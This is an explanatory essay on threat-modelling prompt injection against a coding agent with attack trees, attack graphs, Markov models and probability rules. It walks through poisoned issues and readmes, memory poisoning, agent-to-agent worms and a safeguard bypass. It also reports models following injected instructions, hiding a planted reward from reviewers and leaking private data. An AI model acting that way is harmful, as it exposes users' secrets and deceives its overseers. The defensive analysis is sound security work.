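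GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a defense at the retrieval stage. The filter ranks each piece of content by its author's relationship to the repository and by whether a maintainer has approved it, and the agent sees only what reaches a chosen level. If the company admits only owners, members and collaborators, a stranger's issue never reaches the model. GitHub Next suggests a lower level for triage, which lets past contributors through. An attacker could then get a harmless spelling correction accepted and file the poisoned issue as a contributor. The filter helps less against a poisoned readme. The readme would be on a repository's main branch, where all content gets the highest rank, and the filter doesn't apply if the agent finds the readme on an ordinary website.

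Every set contains $c$, so a model that refused every payload would stop all six attacks. Nakibly and Babo gave their 43 attacks to five models, with simulated tools and one attempt per attack. Four models never carried out the attacker's instructions, but GPT-5.6 Luna, a small, fast model, did so in eight attacks. A company might well choose a small, fast model for an agent that runs on every new issue. The attacker can also rewrite a payload that fails. GitHub had safeguards against Levi's attack, but after repeated attempts he got past them by adding the word "Additionally".

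For the action stage, GitHub (2025) announced a scan for secrets, such as access keys, in the data that agents send to public repositories through its MCP server. Ordinary source code contains no such secrets, so all six sets remain. The defense suits a tree with a different root, "a password becomes public".

Blocking web requests removes $w$ from both routes and leaves four sets. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a firewall of this kind in Agentic Workflows, and a stage that holds all the agent's writes to GitHub until software has checked them. Those checks can limit the agent to certain kinds of update, cap their number, and strip out secrets or web addresses. But an agent that answers issues has to be able to comment, and Levi's attack published the private readme in a comment. Because an attacker needs only one set, going from six to four doesn't mean the risk falls by a third.

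An access token is the credential that determines what the agent can read and change. If the token doesn't cover private repositories, $p$ is impossible and no set remains. This is the strongest defense in the table that a company can deploy today, but it prevents the agent from tracing a bug into private code. A compromise is to withhold private access only during triage, which leaves the readme route open, with three sets.

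Invariant Labs proposes a rule that blocks any tool call to a second repository in the same session. If the agent fetches the issue with a tool call, the rule stops the issue route at $p$, because the issue and the private code are in different repositories. On the readme route, it stops the comment and the pull request, which would go to a public repository after the agent had read a private one. The remaining set is $\{r,s,c,p,w\}$, in which the agent finds the readme on a website, reads one private repository and sends the code to another website. Blocking web requests would remove this set too, so the two defenses together leave no attack, although each fails alone. The agent can still read private code in separate sessions.

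A more flexible rule would use labels to track the data. GitHub Next describes how a system can allow an agent to read a private repository only if the agent already carries that repository's label, and then to write only to places that also carry it. This rule would block a comment on a public issue. At the time of GitHub Next's description, the system recorded these labels but did not yet enforce them, and GitHub Next concedes that the filter cannot prevent leaks between repositories.

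### A reviewer who approves without reading

The company could instead have a person review everything before the agent publishes it. Call this defense $d$. The attack can still succeed if the reviewer approves without reading, which is a counter to the defense, $e$. The publishing node in both sequences becomes

$$(m\lor q\lor w)\land(\lnot d\lor e).$$

With the review in place, the tree still has six minimal attack sets, and each now has $e$ as a sixth leaf. For instance, $\{i,t,c,p,q\}$ becomes $\{i,t,c,p,q,e\}$. Without the counter, the tree would show the review stopping every attack.

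It is worth including because, although the program in Invariant Labs' test asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, the researchers observe, without giving figures, that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. The review also has to happen before the agent opens a pull request, because in a public repository the code becomes public when the request is opened. Programmers usually review pull requests after that point.

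The notation makes $e$ an attacker's node, although the reviewer is the one who fails to read. An attacker can make that failure more likely. In one of the attacks that Nakibly and Babo found, the payload asked a coding agent to add a hidden reward for one user to a game program, keep it secret during review, and disguise the name with an encoding if necessary. A reviewer could read every line of such a change and still approve it. The tree therefore needs a further counter, "the reviewer reads the text but doesn't recognize the harm", which remains after the company has trained its reviewers to read everything.

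Human approval at the retrieval stage has a similar weakness. In GitHub Next's system, a maintainer can mark a stranger's issue as trusted with a label or, if the project allows it, a thumbs-up. On the web page, one poisoned issue in Google's gemini-cli project looked like an ordinary bug report about keys with special characters, but its raw text contained a hidden comment with instructions for the project's agent to copy out an access token. A maintainer could have read the whole visible report carefully and still approved the issue, passing the payload on to the agent.

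### The lethal trifecta as an AND node

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned users against giving an agent three things at once: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The GitHub MCP server supplied all three in one tool. If the leaves of the company's tree stand for what the agent is able to do, untrusted content corresponds to $(i\land t)\lor(r\land s)$, private data to $p$, and a way out to $m\lor q\lor w$. The trifecta is the AND of these three, which is also the tree's formula when $c$ is true.

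The difference is compliance, which Willison leaves out on purpose. He argues that nobody knows how to make a model ignore injected instructions every time, and that a filter that catches 95% of attacks would be inadequate by the standards of web security. It is cautious to assume that the model will always comply, and doing so lets the defender focus on the parts of the system that ordinary code can control.

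An AND node fails if any one of its children fails, so the company can stop the attack by removing any of the three. Two of them are harder to remove because they are OR nodes, which fail only if all their children fail. To remove the way out, the company has to find and close every route. Its tree lists three, but Willison describes the possible routes as almost limitless, including loading an image or offering the user a link to click. Private access, by contrast, depends on one token. Even so, Willison reports that vendors usually fixed such flaws by closing the route that the attack had used, presumably because the product still needed the data.

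Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the same idea into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should have a human or some other reliable check to supervise it. The company can give up A by having the agent read only trusted authors, B by using the restricted token, or C by having a person approve whatever the agent publishes, all of which are defenses in the tree. Meta acknowledges that approval can fail when a user confirms a warning blindly, which is the counter $e$.

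Property C is broader than Willison's third element because it includes changes that send no data anywhere. This matters for attacks that don't aim to steal data. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) calls the trifecta "the precondition for prompt injection attacks", which is too strong. The fake license fee in Zscaler's report required an agent that could pay, but no private data had to leave. Of Nakibly and Babo's 43 attacks, 16 tried to use the agent for a side job, such as starring the attacker's repositories, and eight tried to falsify its verdict on an issue. An agent with only properties A and C satisfies Meta's rule and could still be made to do either. Meta presents the rule only as protection against the most serious consequences. The AND node applies only to the goal at the root of its tree, so a different goal needs its own tree.

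A plain AND node also leaves out order. Meta describes an attack as a chain from A to B to C, so it allows an agent to change its properties during a session. For example, the agent might browse the web and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. A plain AND over the whole session would forbid this because the agent has had all three properties at some point, but a sequential AND would allow it because the agent can't communicate after it opens those systems.

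But the steps in the chain can come in more than one order. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu et al., 2026) tested models that already had a customer's private details in their context for a legitimate task. An untrusted memo claimed that a tool needed those details. In 40 of the 90 sessions with a policy against sharing them, the model put protected details into its tool call. The experiment captured the calls without sending them. The attack had no step that fetched private data, so a defense that monitored for such a step would not have detected it.

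The same could happen at the company. A developer asks the agent to fix a bug, the agent reads the private code, and only then does it search for a dependency's readme and find the payload. The tree above excludes this attack, because it puts $p$ after $c$. Reading the code has to come before publishing, but it can come before or after the injection. The readme sequence should therefore be

$$\text{SAND}\big(\text{AND}(\text{SAND}(r,s,c),\,p),\ \text{OR}(m,q,w)\big),$$

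and the issue sequence needs the same change. The six minimal attack sets stay the same, since they don't record order. What changes is the value of a defense that cuts off private code as soon as the agent has read something untrusted. In the original tree it stops every attack, and in the corrected one it comes too late if the agent has already read the code.

Private material can also become public without an attacker. Glow's *PixelLeak*, published in September 2026, reports more than 13,000 internal images on public GitHub pages, from developers at over 300 organizations. The developers had asked coding agents to summarize their changes and attach screenshots for review, and the agents put the screenshots where anyone could see them. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports that some showed billing records. The agents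 needed only private data and a way to publish, so they could have leaked the images while obeying the Rule of Two. Meta lists agent mistakes among the risks that the rule doesn't cover. The company's tree doesn't cover them either, because each of its attacks begins with a planted payload. To include them, the analyst would have to add a leaf for agent error, as in a fault tree.

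## Memory, repetition and an opponent who adapts

The company's tree describes one agent in one session, with a payload that stays the same. But many agents keep notes from one session to the next, and some pass messages to other agents. Models respond partly at random, and an attacker whose payload fails can write another. A tree can cover all of this, but it becomes larger or less clear. Security researchers have also developed other ways to model attacks that cover it more naturally but need more information.

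### A payload in memory

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one with memory might save the instruction as a preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left its context.

The harmful action in the first session is a write to memory. According to *Hidden in Memory* (2026), this can be the only tool call that the attack hijacks directly. The saved entry then sets up the attack in later sessions. Agents may also trust it more than the email because, as *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) points out, they retrieve memory entries without checking where they came from.

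An agent's action in one session can set up the attack in another, which creates a loop that a tree can't represent. How much this matters depends on how the payload lasts. Yang and colleagues distinguish persistence, where the agent keeps retrieving the original entry, from propagation, where later sessions write the payload into further entries. Persistence alone fits in a tree, because the payload enters memory once and an OR node can list the later sessions in which the agent might retrieve and follow it. Propagation does create a loop, and it is common. Yang and colleagues tested five memory systems on sequences of tasks, with the payload planted in the first session. Of the later sessions that retrieved poisoned entries, between 18% and 40%, depending on the system, retrieved at least one that a session after the first had written or altered.

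The loop doesn't affect whether harm is possible, because any attack that goes through a copy contains steps the attacker could have skipped and so isn't a minimal attack set. The loop matters once the defender deletes the original entry, because the copies survive. To show this, the analyst has to unroll the loop by drawing the sessions one after another. If each of ten sessions may or may not make a copy, the tree has to represent $2^{10}=1{,}024$ histories, and it still leaves out an attack in the eleventh session.

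*Attack Tree Generation via Process Mining* (2024) proposes an operator that stands for any number of repetitions of a branch, including none. This keeps the drawing small, but the tree then contains infinitely many attacks, so nobody can list them all. Kordy and colleagues describe a more radical change in their 2013 survey. Researchers trying to model a GSM phone network with attack trees ran into loops, so they created "attack jungles", which allow loops, shared nodes and several roots.

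A simpler fix is to split the loop into two trees. The first has "the payload is in memory" as its root and the memory write as its last step. The second has the harm as its root and "the payload is in memory" as a leaf under setup. Both trees stay readable, but neither shows how long the entry lasts or how many copies there are.

A Markov chain can represent how long the entry lasts. It consists of states and the probabilities of moving between them, where the next state depends only on the current one. Suppose that in each session a poisoned entry causes the harm with probability $h$, drops out of memory with probability $f$, and otherwise stays as it is. The probability $x$ that it ever causes the harm satisfies

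$$x=h+(1-h-f)\,x,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{h}{h+f}.$$

With $h=0.1$ and $f=0.3$, this is 25%. A tree unrolled to three sessions would give 19.6%.

The difficulty is estimating $f$. In sequences of up to 60 sessions, Yang and colleagues found that attacks became rarer over time with four of the five memory systems. With Letta, the fifth, attacks continued in about 15% of sessions, probably because Letta supplies a core memory to every session. But when the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations, the agents using Letta carried out no attacks in later sessions.

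### Compliance as a matter of chance

Whether the victim's model complies with an injected instruction is a matter of chance, and memory adds more steps that the attacker doesn't control. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a memory poisoning attack works only if the agent saves the payload, retrieves it for a later request and changes its behavior as a result.

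The simple fix is to mark these leaves as chance nodes and give each a probability. The analyst then has to decide whether later sessions are independent or repeat the result of an earlier one. In Yang and colleagues' experiments with their basic payloads, agents using Letta pursued the attacker's goal in 15.3% of later sessions. Runs averaged between seven and eight later sessions, so if these were independent, roughly 70% of runs would include at least one attack. Only 16.7% did, with about seven attacks each. Agents using another system, Graphiti, pursued the goal in only 7.8% of later sessions, but 24.7% of runs included at least one attack. A tree that gave every session its own independent leaf would greatly overstate how many of Letta's users suffer an attack and understate how many attacks each affected user suffers.

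A probability on a leaf also leaves out what the attacker does after seeing the result. Suppose an attacker has two payloads, which work 30% and 20% of the time, and the maintainers block the attacker's account after a failure with probability 0.5. The attacker succeeds with probability $0.3+0.7\times0.5\times0.2=0.37$ by starting with the better payload, and $0.2+0.8\times0.5\times0.3=0.32$ by starting with the worse one. An OR node over the two payloads cannot represent the order or the block. The analyst could draw each order as a separate branch, with leaves for "the first payload failed" and "the account is still open", but the tree would grow with every further attempt.

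A Markov decision process is a Markov chain in which someone chooses an action in each state, and the action affects the probabilities of the next state. Software can then compute the attacker's best plan, including what to do after each failure. It needs a probability for every result of every action in every state. The main obstacle is the number of states, which can double with every yes-or-no fact the model tracks. Twenty such facts can produce about a million states.

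### An attacker who sees the defense

In *Quantitative Evaluation of Attack Defense Trees*, Jensen, Larsen and colleagues have the attacker ask whether any set of attack steps succeeds against the defenses in place, and the defender ask whether any set of defenses stops every possible set of attack steps. An analyst can use an attack-defense tree to answer both questions, so the tree can account for an attacker who sees a defense and switches to another branch, if the analyst has drawn that branch.

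Suppose the company can choose between two filters for incoming issues, $a$ and $b$. Let $p_a$ stand for a payload that gets past the first and $p_b$ for one that gets past the second. With the defender's goal at the root, the tree is

$$(a\land\lnot p_a)\lor(b\land\lnot p_b).$$

This tree represents a game in which the defender moves first and the attacker responds, and the defender wins by choosing a filter that no payload gets past. Kordy, Mauw and colleagues (2010) proved in *Attack–Defense Trees and Two-Player Binary Zero-Sum Extensive Form Games Are Equivalent* that any game in which two players take turns and one of them wins can be turned into an attack-defense tree, and any such tree into a game. To turn a game into a tree, they make each option an action and attach the rest of the game to it as a countermeasure.

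The tree form can therefore express adaptation, but it needs a branch for every sequence of moves. Six moves with three options each require 729 branches. The equivalence also covers only who can win, not how likely a win is or what resources it takes.

For injection, the bigger problem is deciding whether $p_a$ exists. If the analyst assumes that some payload always gets past a filter, the filter has no value in the tree. Assuming that none does gives a result that holds only until someone writes a better payload, as Levi did against GitHub's safeguards. Yang and colleagues automated this kind of rewriting, and in all five memory systems their improved payloads raised the share of later sessions with an attack.

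A stochastic game avoids this all-or-nothing choice because both players' moves affect the probability of each result. In *Quantitative Verification and Synthesis of Attack-Defence Scenarios*, Aslanyan, Nielson and Parker extend attack-defense trees to include the order of actions and strategies that depend on earlier moves, then translate the trees into stochastic games that software can analyze. *The Value of Attack-Defence Diagrams* also models time, cost, and attackers and defenders who learn from earlier steps. This model suits an attacker who improves a payload after each failure, but someone has to estimate how fast the attacker learns.

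Defenders also act during an attack. In *A Formal Verification Approach to Handle Attack Graphs*, Catta, Leneutre and colleagues model defenders who can undo an attacker's progress. In their example, an attacker who controls a web server can steal a password and take over a second server. The attacker needs the password and the second server to reach one database, but only the second server to reach another. Changing the password in time protects the first database but not the second. Each defender knows only whether the one step it can undo has happened. Deleting a poisoned memory entry would be a similar defense, and an agent's owner might likewise not know that other entries contain the payload.

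### Spread between agents

An agent that follows a payload may also pass it on. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes two earlier demonstrations. Morris II used prompts that copied themselves between AI applications, and Prompt Infection spread through messages sent directly between models. Neither persisted between sessions. The 2026 paper combines spreading with files that remain from one session to the next.

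Suppose an attacker's payload reaches agent A, and only agent D can publish private code. If agents B and C can pass messages on, there are five routes from A to D: directly, through B, through C, through B then C, or through C then B. A tree can list all five. With ten agents that can all message one another, there are 109,601 routes from A to D, too many for a readable tree. A graph in which routes share nodes can represent them all with ten nodes and 90 arrows.

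*AgentWorm* (2026) instead borrows a model from epidemiology, which multiplies the number of agents an infected agent contacts by the rate at which they catch the payload. With five contacts and rates of 84% and 40% for two AI models, each infected agent would infect 4.2 and 2 others, respectively. In this projection, the payload keeps spreading if that number is above one. The calculation assumes that every agent has the same number of contacts. A defender can use it to estimate how large an outbreak might get, but not to choose which of the 90 links to cut.

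### Attack graphs and MulVAL's rules

Researchers developed attack graphs for the same problem in computer networks, where an intruder uses each captured machine to reach others. In a state-based attack graph, each node is a state of the whole network and each arrow is an action that changes it. *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs*, by Sheyner and Wing, describes a tool that generates these graphs automatically. The tool takes a list of machines with their software and flaws, the connections between them, and rules that give each attack's preconditions and effects, and finds every sequence of actions that leads to the attacker's goal.

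For a network with a few machines, the graph had 362 states. The software found that preventing a single action, a scan through a misconfigured proxy server, would make the goal unreachable. That result depends on what the rules include. One rule lets the attacker take over a machine through a malicious web page but leaves out the work of getting someone to visit the page. That work corresponds to the retrieval stage of an injection.

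State-based graphs grow very fast. In *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006) ran Sheyner's tool on a network of ten machines with five flaws each and got a graph with ten million edges. They proposed logical attack graphs, in which each node is a single statement, such as "the attacker can run programs on the file server". A statement is true if at least one rule supports it, and a rule applies only if all its conditions are true, so the graph is made of OR and AND nodes. They call a logical attack graph a special case of Schneier's attack tree, although its branches can share nodes.

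The rules come from MulVAL, a program that Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005), in *MulVAL*, built to analyze networks. Its central rule, slightly simplified and in different notation, is

$$\text{run}(k,m,u)\Leftarrow\text{service}(m,s,n,u)\land\text{flaw}(m,s)\land\text{reach}(k,m,n).$$

In MulVAL, an attacker can run any program on a machine with a user's rights if three conditions hold: a service on the machine runs with those rights and listens on a port, the service has a flaw that gives a remote attacker its rights, and the attacker can reach the port. Scanners and a public database of flaws provide the data for the first two conditions. The third can follow from another rule: an attacker who can run programs on one machine can reach every port that the network lets that machine reach. MulVAL applies its rules until they yield nothing new.

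The size of a logical attack graph grows at most with the square of the number of machines, and Ou and colleagues generated graphs for fully connected networks of 1,000 machines on an ordinary computer of the time. Loops in the rules don't keep the program running forever, because it stores what it has already derived. For example, one rule lets an attacker with full control of a machine change its files, and another lets an attacker who can change the files gain full control. The program derives neither ability unless the attacker can first get in some other way.

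The same kind of rule can describe both memory and spread between agents. Let $g$ be an agent, and let $x$ and $y$ be places that hold text, such as an issue, a memory or a shared document:

$$\text{infected}(g)\Leftarrow\text{reads}(g,x)\land\text{poisoned}(x),$$
$$\text{poisoned}(y)\Leftarrow\text{infected}(g)\land\text{writes}(g,y).$$

If $y$ is the agent's own memory, the payload lasts into later sessions. If $y$ is a document that another agent reads, the payload spreads to that agent. The graph has one node for each agent, each place and each link between them, regardless of how many sessions the attack takes.

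These two rules assume that every agent follows every payload it reads and that nobody removes one. They also need a full list of what each agent reads and writes. A network scanner can produce a similar list for machines, but an agent that searches the web may read almost anything. ATAG, a more recent tool, extends MulVAL to AI agents.

### Probabilities on a graph with loops

A Bayesian attack graph adds chance to an attack graph. Each node $v$ has its own probability $p(v)$, which is the chance that the step works once its conditions are met. In the usual calculation, the probability that the attacker reaches the node is

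$$P(v)=p(v)\prod_u P(u)\quad\text{for an AND node},$$
$$P(v)=p(v)\Big[1-\prod_u\big(1-P(u)\big)\Big]\quad\text{for an OR node},$$

where $u$ runs over the nodes with arrows into $v$. These formulas treat the nodes $u$ as independent, which is wrong if they depend on the same earlier step. Matthews, Mace and colleagues (2020), in *Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs*, give an example from a small company network where the formulas yield 77.95% and the correct answer is 71.04%.

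Loops are a more basic problem, because the probability of each node in a loop depends on the others, so none can be calculated first. Earlier researchers removed arrows until no loops were left. Matthews and colleagues object that an attacker may need a removed arrow to reach a node for the first time. They instead treat the graph as a logic circuit. In their model, the outcome of each node's own chance is drawn once, in advance, and the set of nodes the attacker can reach is then updated repeatedly until it stops changing. It must stop changing because reached nodes stay reached. A node's probability is the chance that the attacker has reached it by then.

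Their algorithm approximates this by letting each node contribute only once to the probability of another. On small graphs without loops, its average error was 0.011. The algorithm took about 155 minutes on a graph of 15,000 nodes in which every non-leaf node was part of a loop. An exact method took about as long on 24 nodes as the algorithm did on 11,500.

The method draws each chance only once, which is a problem for injection. A model that refuses a payload in one session would refuse it in every session, and a payload in memory would never drop out. That resembles the results for Letta in short runs, but not the results for systems whose agents follow a payload only occasionally. The probabilities it needs are also harder to get for injection. Matthews and colleagues take theirs from a public database that rates how difficult each software flaw is to exploit, with 0.71 for an easy one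 and 0.35 for a hard one. They call this useful but very abstract. A payload has no such fixed rating, because its success depends on the model, the task and the surrounding text.

### The case for a simple tree

People who prefer trees can reply that a model helps only if someone draws it and others read it. Kordy and colleagues argued in 2010 that attack trees are useful because people from different disciplines can understand them, and because a team can start with a small, obviously incomplete tree and add to it. They offered no evidence from users, but developers of attack graphs have acknowledged that their own models can be hard to draw and read. Sheyner and Wing reproduce a hand-drawn attack graph of the kind that covers a wall from floor to ceiling. The slowest part of their software is arranging the graph on the screen, and users sometimes have to work without the picture when the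 graph is large.

*Graph models for Cybersecurity* cites a 2017 review that also found trees more convenient and faster to compute with than general graphs. The speed advantage shrinks when the same leaf appears in many places, as it does in an unrolled loop. As a compromise, Aslanyan and colleagues let the analyst draw a tree and have software turn it into a game. The reader gets a familiar diagram, but the analyst still has to supply the probabilities.

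How much detail the company needs depends on the defense it is considering. To judge a filter, it has to know how an attacker would respond and how often the model complies, and a plain tree includes neither. A token that can't read private code works the same way whatever the payload contains and however often the attacker tries. The company can therefore judge that defense from the tree alone, provided that no private code is already in the agent's memory and that the agent can't pass the payload to another agent with wider access.

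## Carrying numbers up the tree

The value of a filter that catches most payloads depends on how often the attack would otherwise succeed. To estimate that, an analyst gives each leaf a number and works up the tree to calculate one for the root. This method is as old as attack trees. According to Kordy and colleagues, Weiss already proposed a bottom-up calculation, and Schneier's marking of leaves as possible or impossible is a simple example.

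### One rule for each kind of node

An attribute is a kind of value, such as probability, cost or difficulty. To calculate one, the analyst needs a value for every leaf, a rule for AND nodes and a rule for OR nodes. The calculation visits each node once, so even a large tree takes little time.

| Attribute | AND node | OR node |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | $\prod_i p_i$ | $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$ |
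| Least cost to the attacker | Sum | Minimum |
| Least difficulty, on a ranked scale | Maximum | Minimum |

Under the rules for difficulty, an attack is as hard as its hardest step, and an attacker with a choice takes the easiest option. A tree with defenses needs one more rule. If a step would succeed with probability $p$ undefended and a defense stops it with probability $d$, the defended step succeeds with probability $p(1-d)$.

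*Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer, 2012) works through an attack on a server. An insider needs a network connection and a colleague's password, a thief can carry the server away, and an outsider has to get past a firewall. If each step succeeds with probability 0.4 and the firewall works with the same probability, the three branches succeed with probabilities of 0.16, 0.4 and $0.4\times0.6=0.24$. The probability at the root, that at least one branch succeeds, is $1-0.84\times0.6\times0.76$, or about 0.617.

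To find the least cost of an attack, they price the connection at €100, the password at €200 and the theft at €400. They drop the outsider's branch because the firewall blocks it, which leaves a minimum of €300. Here the firewall never fails, but in the first calculation it fails most of the time, so the two results don't describe the same server.

They also show that a question like "What are the costs?" is too vague to answer by calculation. The analyst has to decide whose costs to count, whether to find the lowest, average or highest cost, and whether the attacker can reuse a tool after paying for it once. The rules swap for the defender's costs. The defender must block every child of an OR node, so the costs add up, but only needs to block the cheapest child of an AND node.

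Probability is ambiguous too. The OR rule in the table gives the chance that at least one branch works, which assumes that the attacker tries them all. An attacker who can try only one would choose the branch most likely to work, so the rule becomes the maximum of the branch probabilities. In the PIN tree, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues give the notebook theft a probability of 0.07, intercepting transactions 0.95 and exploiting the weak encryption 0.01. An attacker who tries only the theft succeeds 7% of the time, and one who also tries to intercept transactions and exploit the encryption succeeds 7.9% of the time.

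### The issue route in numbers

Take the route in which the attacker files a poisoned issue, with the following values, all chosen for illustration. Anyone can file an issue, so setup has probability 1. The agent reads half of the new issues (0.5). The model follows the payload in one case out of fifty (0.02). Once the model has complied, the harmful action goes through four times out of five (0.8). One attempt then succeeds with probability

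$$1\times0.5\times0.02\times0.8=0.008,$$

or once in 125 attempts on average.

The stages don't have to be independent for this product to be correct, as long as each value is the probability that a stage succeeds given that the earlier ones have. The share of all tool calls that get past the company's checks would be the wrong value for the action stage, because most of those calls have nothing to do with an attack.

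For the readme route, suppose setup has probability 0.2 and retrieval 0.5, with the other stages as before. The route then succeeds with probability 0.0016, and the OR rule gives the root a probability of $1-0.992\times0.9984$, or about 0.0096. Most of that risk comes from issues. If the company adds a filter that stops 90% of payloads in issues, the probability of that route falls to 0.0008 and the readme becomes the more likely route.

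If writing and testing the payload costs the attacker $50 and everything else is free, the least cost of the same route is $50. That is the cost of carrying out the steps once, whether or not the attack succeeds, and with these probabilities it usually fails.

### What independence does to the result

Filing an issue is cheap, so suppose the attacker files a hundred. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

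$$1-(1-0.008)^{100}\approx0.55.$$

Now suppose that any given payload either always or never works on this model, and that 2% of payloads work. A single attempt still succeeds with probability 0.008. But if the attacker sends the same payload a hundred times, there is a 0.98 probability that the payload never works and all hundred attempts fail. If the payload does work, the attack is almost certain to succeed eventually, because the agent has to read an issue and have the action go through only once. The overall probability of success is about 2%.

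The expected number of successes is 0.8 in both cases. In the first, successes are spread over many attackers, and in the second a few attackers have about forty each. An attacker who writes ten payloads and sends each ten times falls in between, with about an 18% chance of at least one success. That chance therefore depends on how many different payloads the attacker tries, which doesn't appear in the tree. The memory experiments with Letta, in which most of the attacks occurred in a few runs, look more like the second case.

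The 55% figure for independent attempts is an upper limit if the attacker picks payloads without regard to earlier results. Let $x$ be the chance that an attempt with a particular payload succeeds, which varies from payload to payload. If the attacker sends the same payload $n$ times, the probability of at least one success is $1-\mathbb{E}[(1-x)^n]$, which is never more than $1-(1-\mathbb{E}[x])^n$. An attacker who learns from failures can exceed 55%.

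Defenses can also depend on each other. Two filters that each stop 90% of payloads would together let through 1% if they failed independently. If they miss the same payloads, they let through 10%, the same as one filter alone.

Kordy, Pouly and Schweitzer, in *A Probabilistic Framework for Security Scenarios with Dependent Actions*, call the assumption that steps are independent unrealistic. They add a Bayesian network, a graph with arrows from each step to the steps whose probability it affects. In their example, an attacker tries to infect a computer with a virus. The owner runs an anti-virus program with probability 0.9 if it is installed, and with probability 0 if it isn't. The probability of infection is the sum of the probabilities of every combination of steps that leads to it.

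With their values, which they chose by intuition, this comes to 29.2%. The ordinary rules, given the same overall frequency for each step, give 30.3%. The two results are close by luck, because the ordinary rules make two errors that nearly cancel. They understate both the chance that the virus arrives and runs (39% instead of 47%) and the chance that a working anti-virus program is there to stop it (23% instead of 38%).

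### The same leaf in two places

Suppose the analyst splits the harm into reading private code and publishing it, and puts "the model complies" under both because both depend on it. If that leaf has probability 0.02 and every other leaf has probability 1, the AND rule gives $0.02\times0.02=0.0004$. The correct probability is 0.02, because a model that has accepted the payload carries out both parts.

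The rule gives the wrong result because it uses only the values of a node's children. Those values contain no record of which event they came from, so giving two leaves the same name and value doesn't fix the error at an AND node that combines them. If the model decides separately at each step whether to follow the injected instructions, the leaves are different events, and the analyst should give them different names.

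In the company's own tree, compliance occurs under an OR node, where the error is smaller and is in the opposite direction. The figure of 0.0096 counts compliance separately on each route. If the model's susceptibility and the action are each a single event in a given run, the correct figure is $(1-0.5\times0.9)\times0.02\times0.8=0.0088$.

Repeated leaves can also change which attack looks cheapest. *On quantitative analysis of attack–defense trees with repeated labels* (Kordy and Wideł, 2018) describes a thief who wants money from a bank account. One fake website captures both the victim's user name and password, so phishing appears twice in the tree. The step-by-step calculation counts its cost twice, which puts the online attack at 210, so filming the victim's PIN and stealing the card looks cheapest, at 165. With phishing counted once, the online attack is the cheapest, at 140, so a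 bank relying on the first calculation would protect its cash machines first when the online attack is cheaper.

The company could make the same mistake with its defenses. Suppose that turning away strangers' issues would cost it $10,000 a year in lost work, turning off the documentation search $8,000, and restricting the token $12,000. The analyst, working up the tree, adds the cheapest way to block the issue route, at $10,000, to the cheapest way to block the readme route, at $8,000, and gets $18,000. But restricting the token would block both routes for a total of $12,000.

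One remedy is to calculate over the minimal attack sets. A set contains each leaf at most once, so the analyst can add the costs within each set and take the smallest total. Calculating the probability takes another step because the sets overlap. All six of the company's sets contain $c$ and $p$, so they tend to succeed or fail together, and the OR rule would overstate the chance that at least one works.

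A decision diagram deals with the overlap by settling one leaf at a time. For any leaf $b$ with probability $p_b$ that is independent of the others,

$$P(\text{root})=p_b\,P(\text{root}\mid b)+(1-p_b)\,P(\text{root}\mid\text{not }b).$$

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues use the tree $\text{AND}(\text{OR}(a,b),\text{OR}(b,c))$, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.6 for $a$, $b$ and $c$. The attacker reaches the root if $b$ happens, and otherwise needs both $a$ and $c$. The probability of reaching the root is therefore $0.05+0.95\times0.06=0.107$, whereas the step-by-step rules give 0.0899. In a larger tree, the software splits on whether each leaf happens and merges identical cases. The resulting diagram can grow exponentially in the worst case, but it usually stays small. The software can also calculate parts of the tree that share no leaves with the rest separately and replace each with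 a single value.

Kordy and Wideł's method keeps the fast calculation but runs it once for each combination of repeated steps that the attacker might use. The bank example needs two runs. The first treats phishing as free and adds its cost once at the end, which gives 140. The second treats phishing as impossible, which gives 165. The smaller result is correct. The number of runs doubles with every repeated step that some attacks can do without. The method covers only steps that are exactly the same event. Kordy and Wideł leave open how to handle weaker dependencies, such as a password that is easier to guess for someone who knows the victim. Two similar payloads also have this weaker kind of dependency.

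### Minimum or product

An analyst who has no probabilities can still rate the difficulty of each step and give an AND node the highest rating among its children. On a scale from 1 to 5, the issue route might have ratings of 1 for setup, 1 for retrieval, 4 for compliance and 2 for action, so its difficulty is 4. The equivalent rule for likelihood gives an AND node the smallest value among its children, so the issue route would get 0.02 instead of 0.008.

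Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues proved that rules of this kind give the right answer even with repeated leaves. The minimum of 0.02 and 0.02 is 0.02, so counting compliance twice doesn't change the result. The proof requires that combining a value with itself changes nothing and that adding an unnecessary step to an attack never affects the result at the root. Both conditions hold when the analyst wants the difficulty of the easiest attack. The second fails for the difficulty of the hardest attack, because an unnecessary step can make an attack harder.

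Minimum and maximum use only the order of the ratings. Multiplication uses their size, which has no meaning on a ranked scale. Suppose one attack has steps of difficulty 2 and 4, and another has two steps of difficulty 3. Their products are 8 and 9, so the second looks harder. If the analyst renumbers the scale so that the fourth level counts as 10, the products become 20 and 9, and the first looks harder. If the analyst uses the maximum instead, the first attack looks harder on both scales.

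Taking the minimum leaves out every step except the hardest. Ten steps that each succeed half the time have a minimum of 0.5, but if they are independent, the whole attack works about once in a thousand attempts. If the company halves the share of issues that its agent reads, the product for the issue route falls to 0.004, but the minimum stays at 0.02. A filter that stops 90% of payloads does change the minimum, because it lowers the probability of compliance, the smallest value, from 0.02 to 0.002. But an analyst who scores defenses by the minimum would see no benefit in a defense on any other step unless it made that step less likely than compliance.

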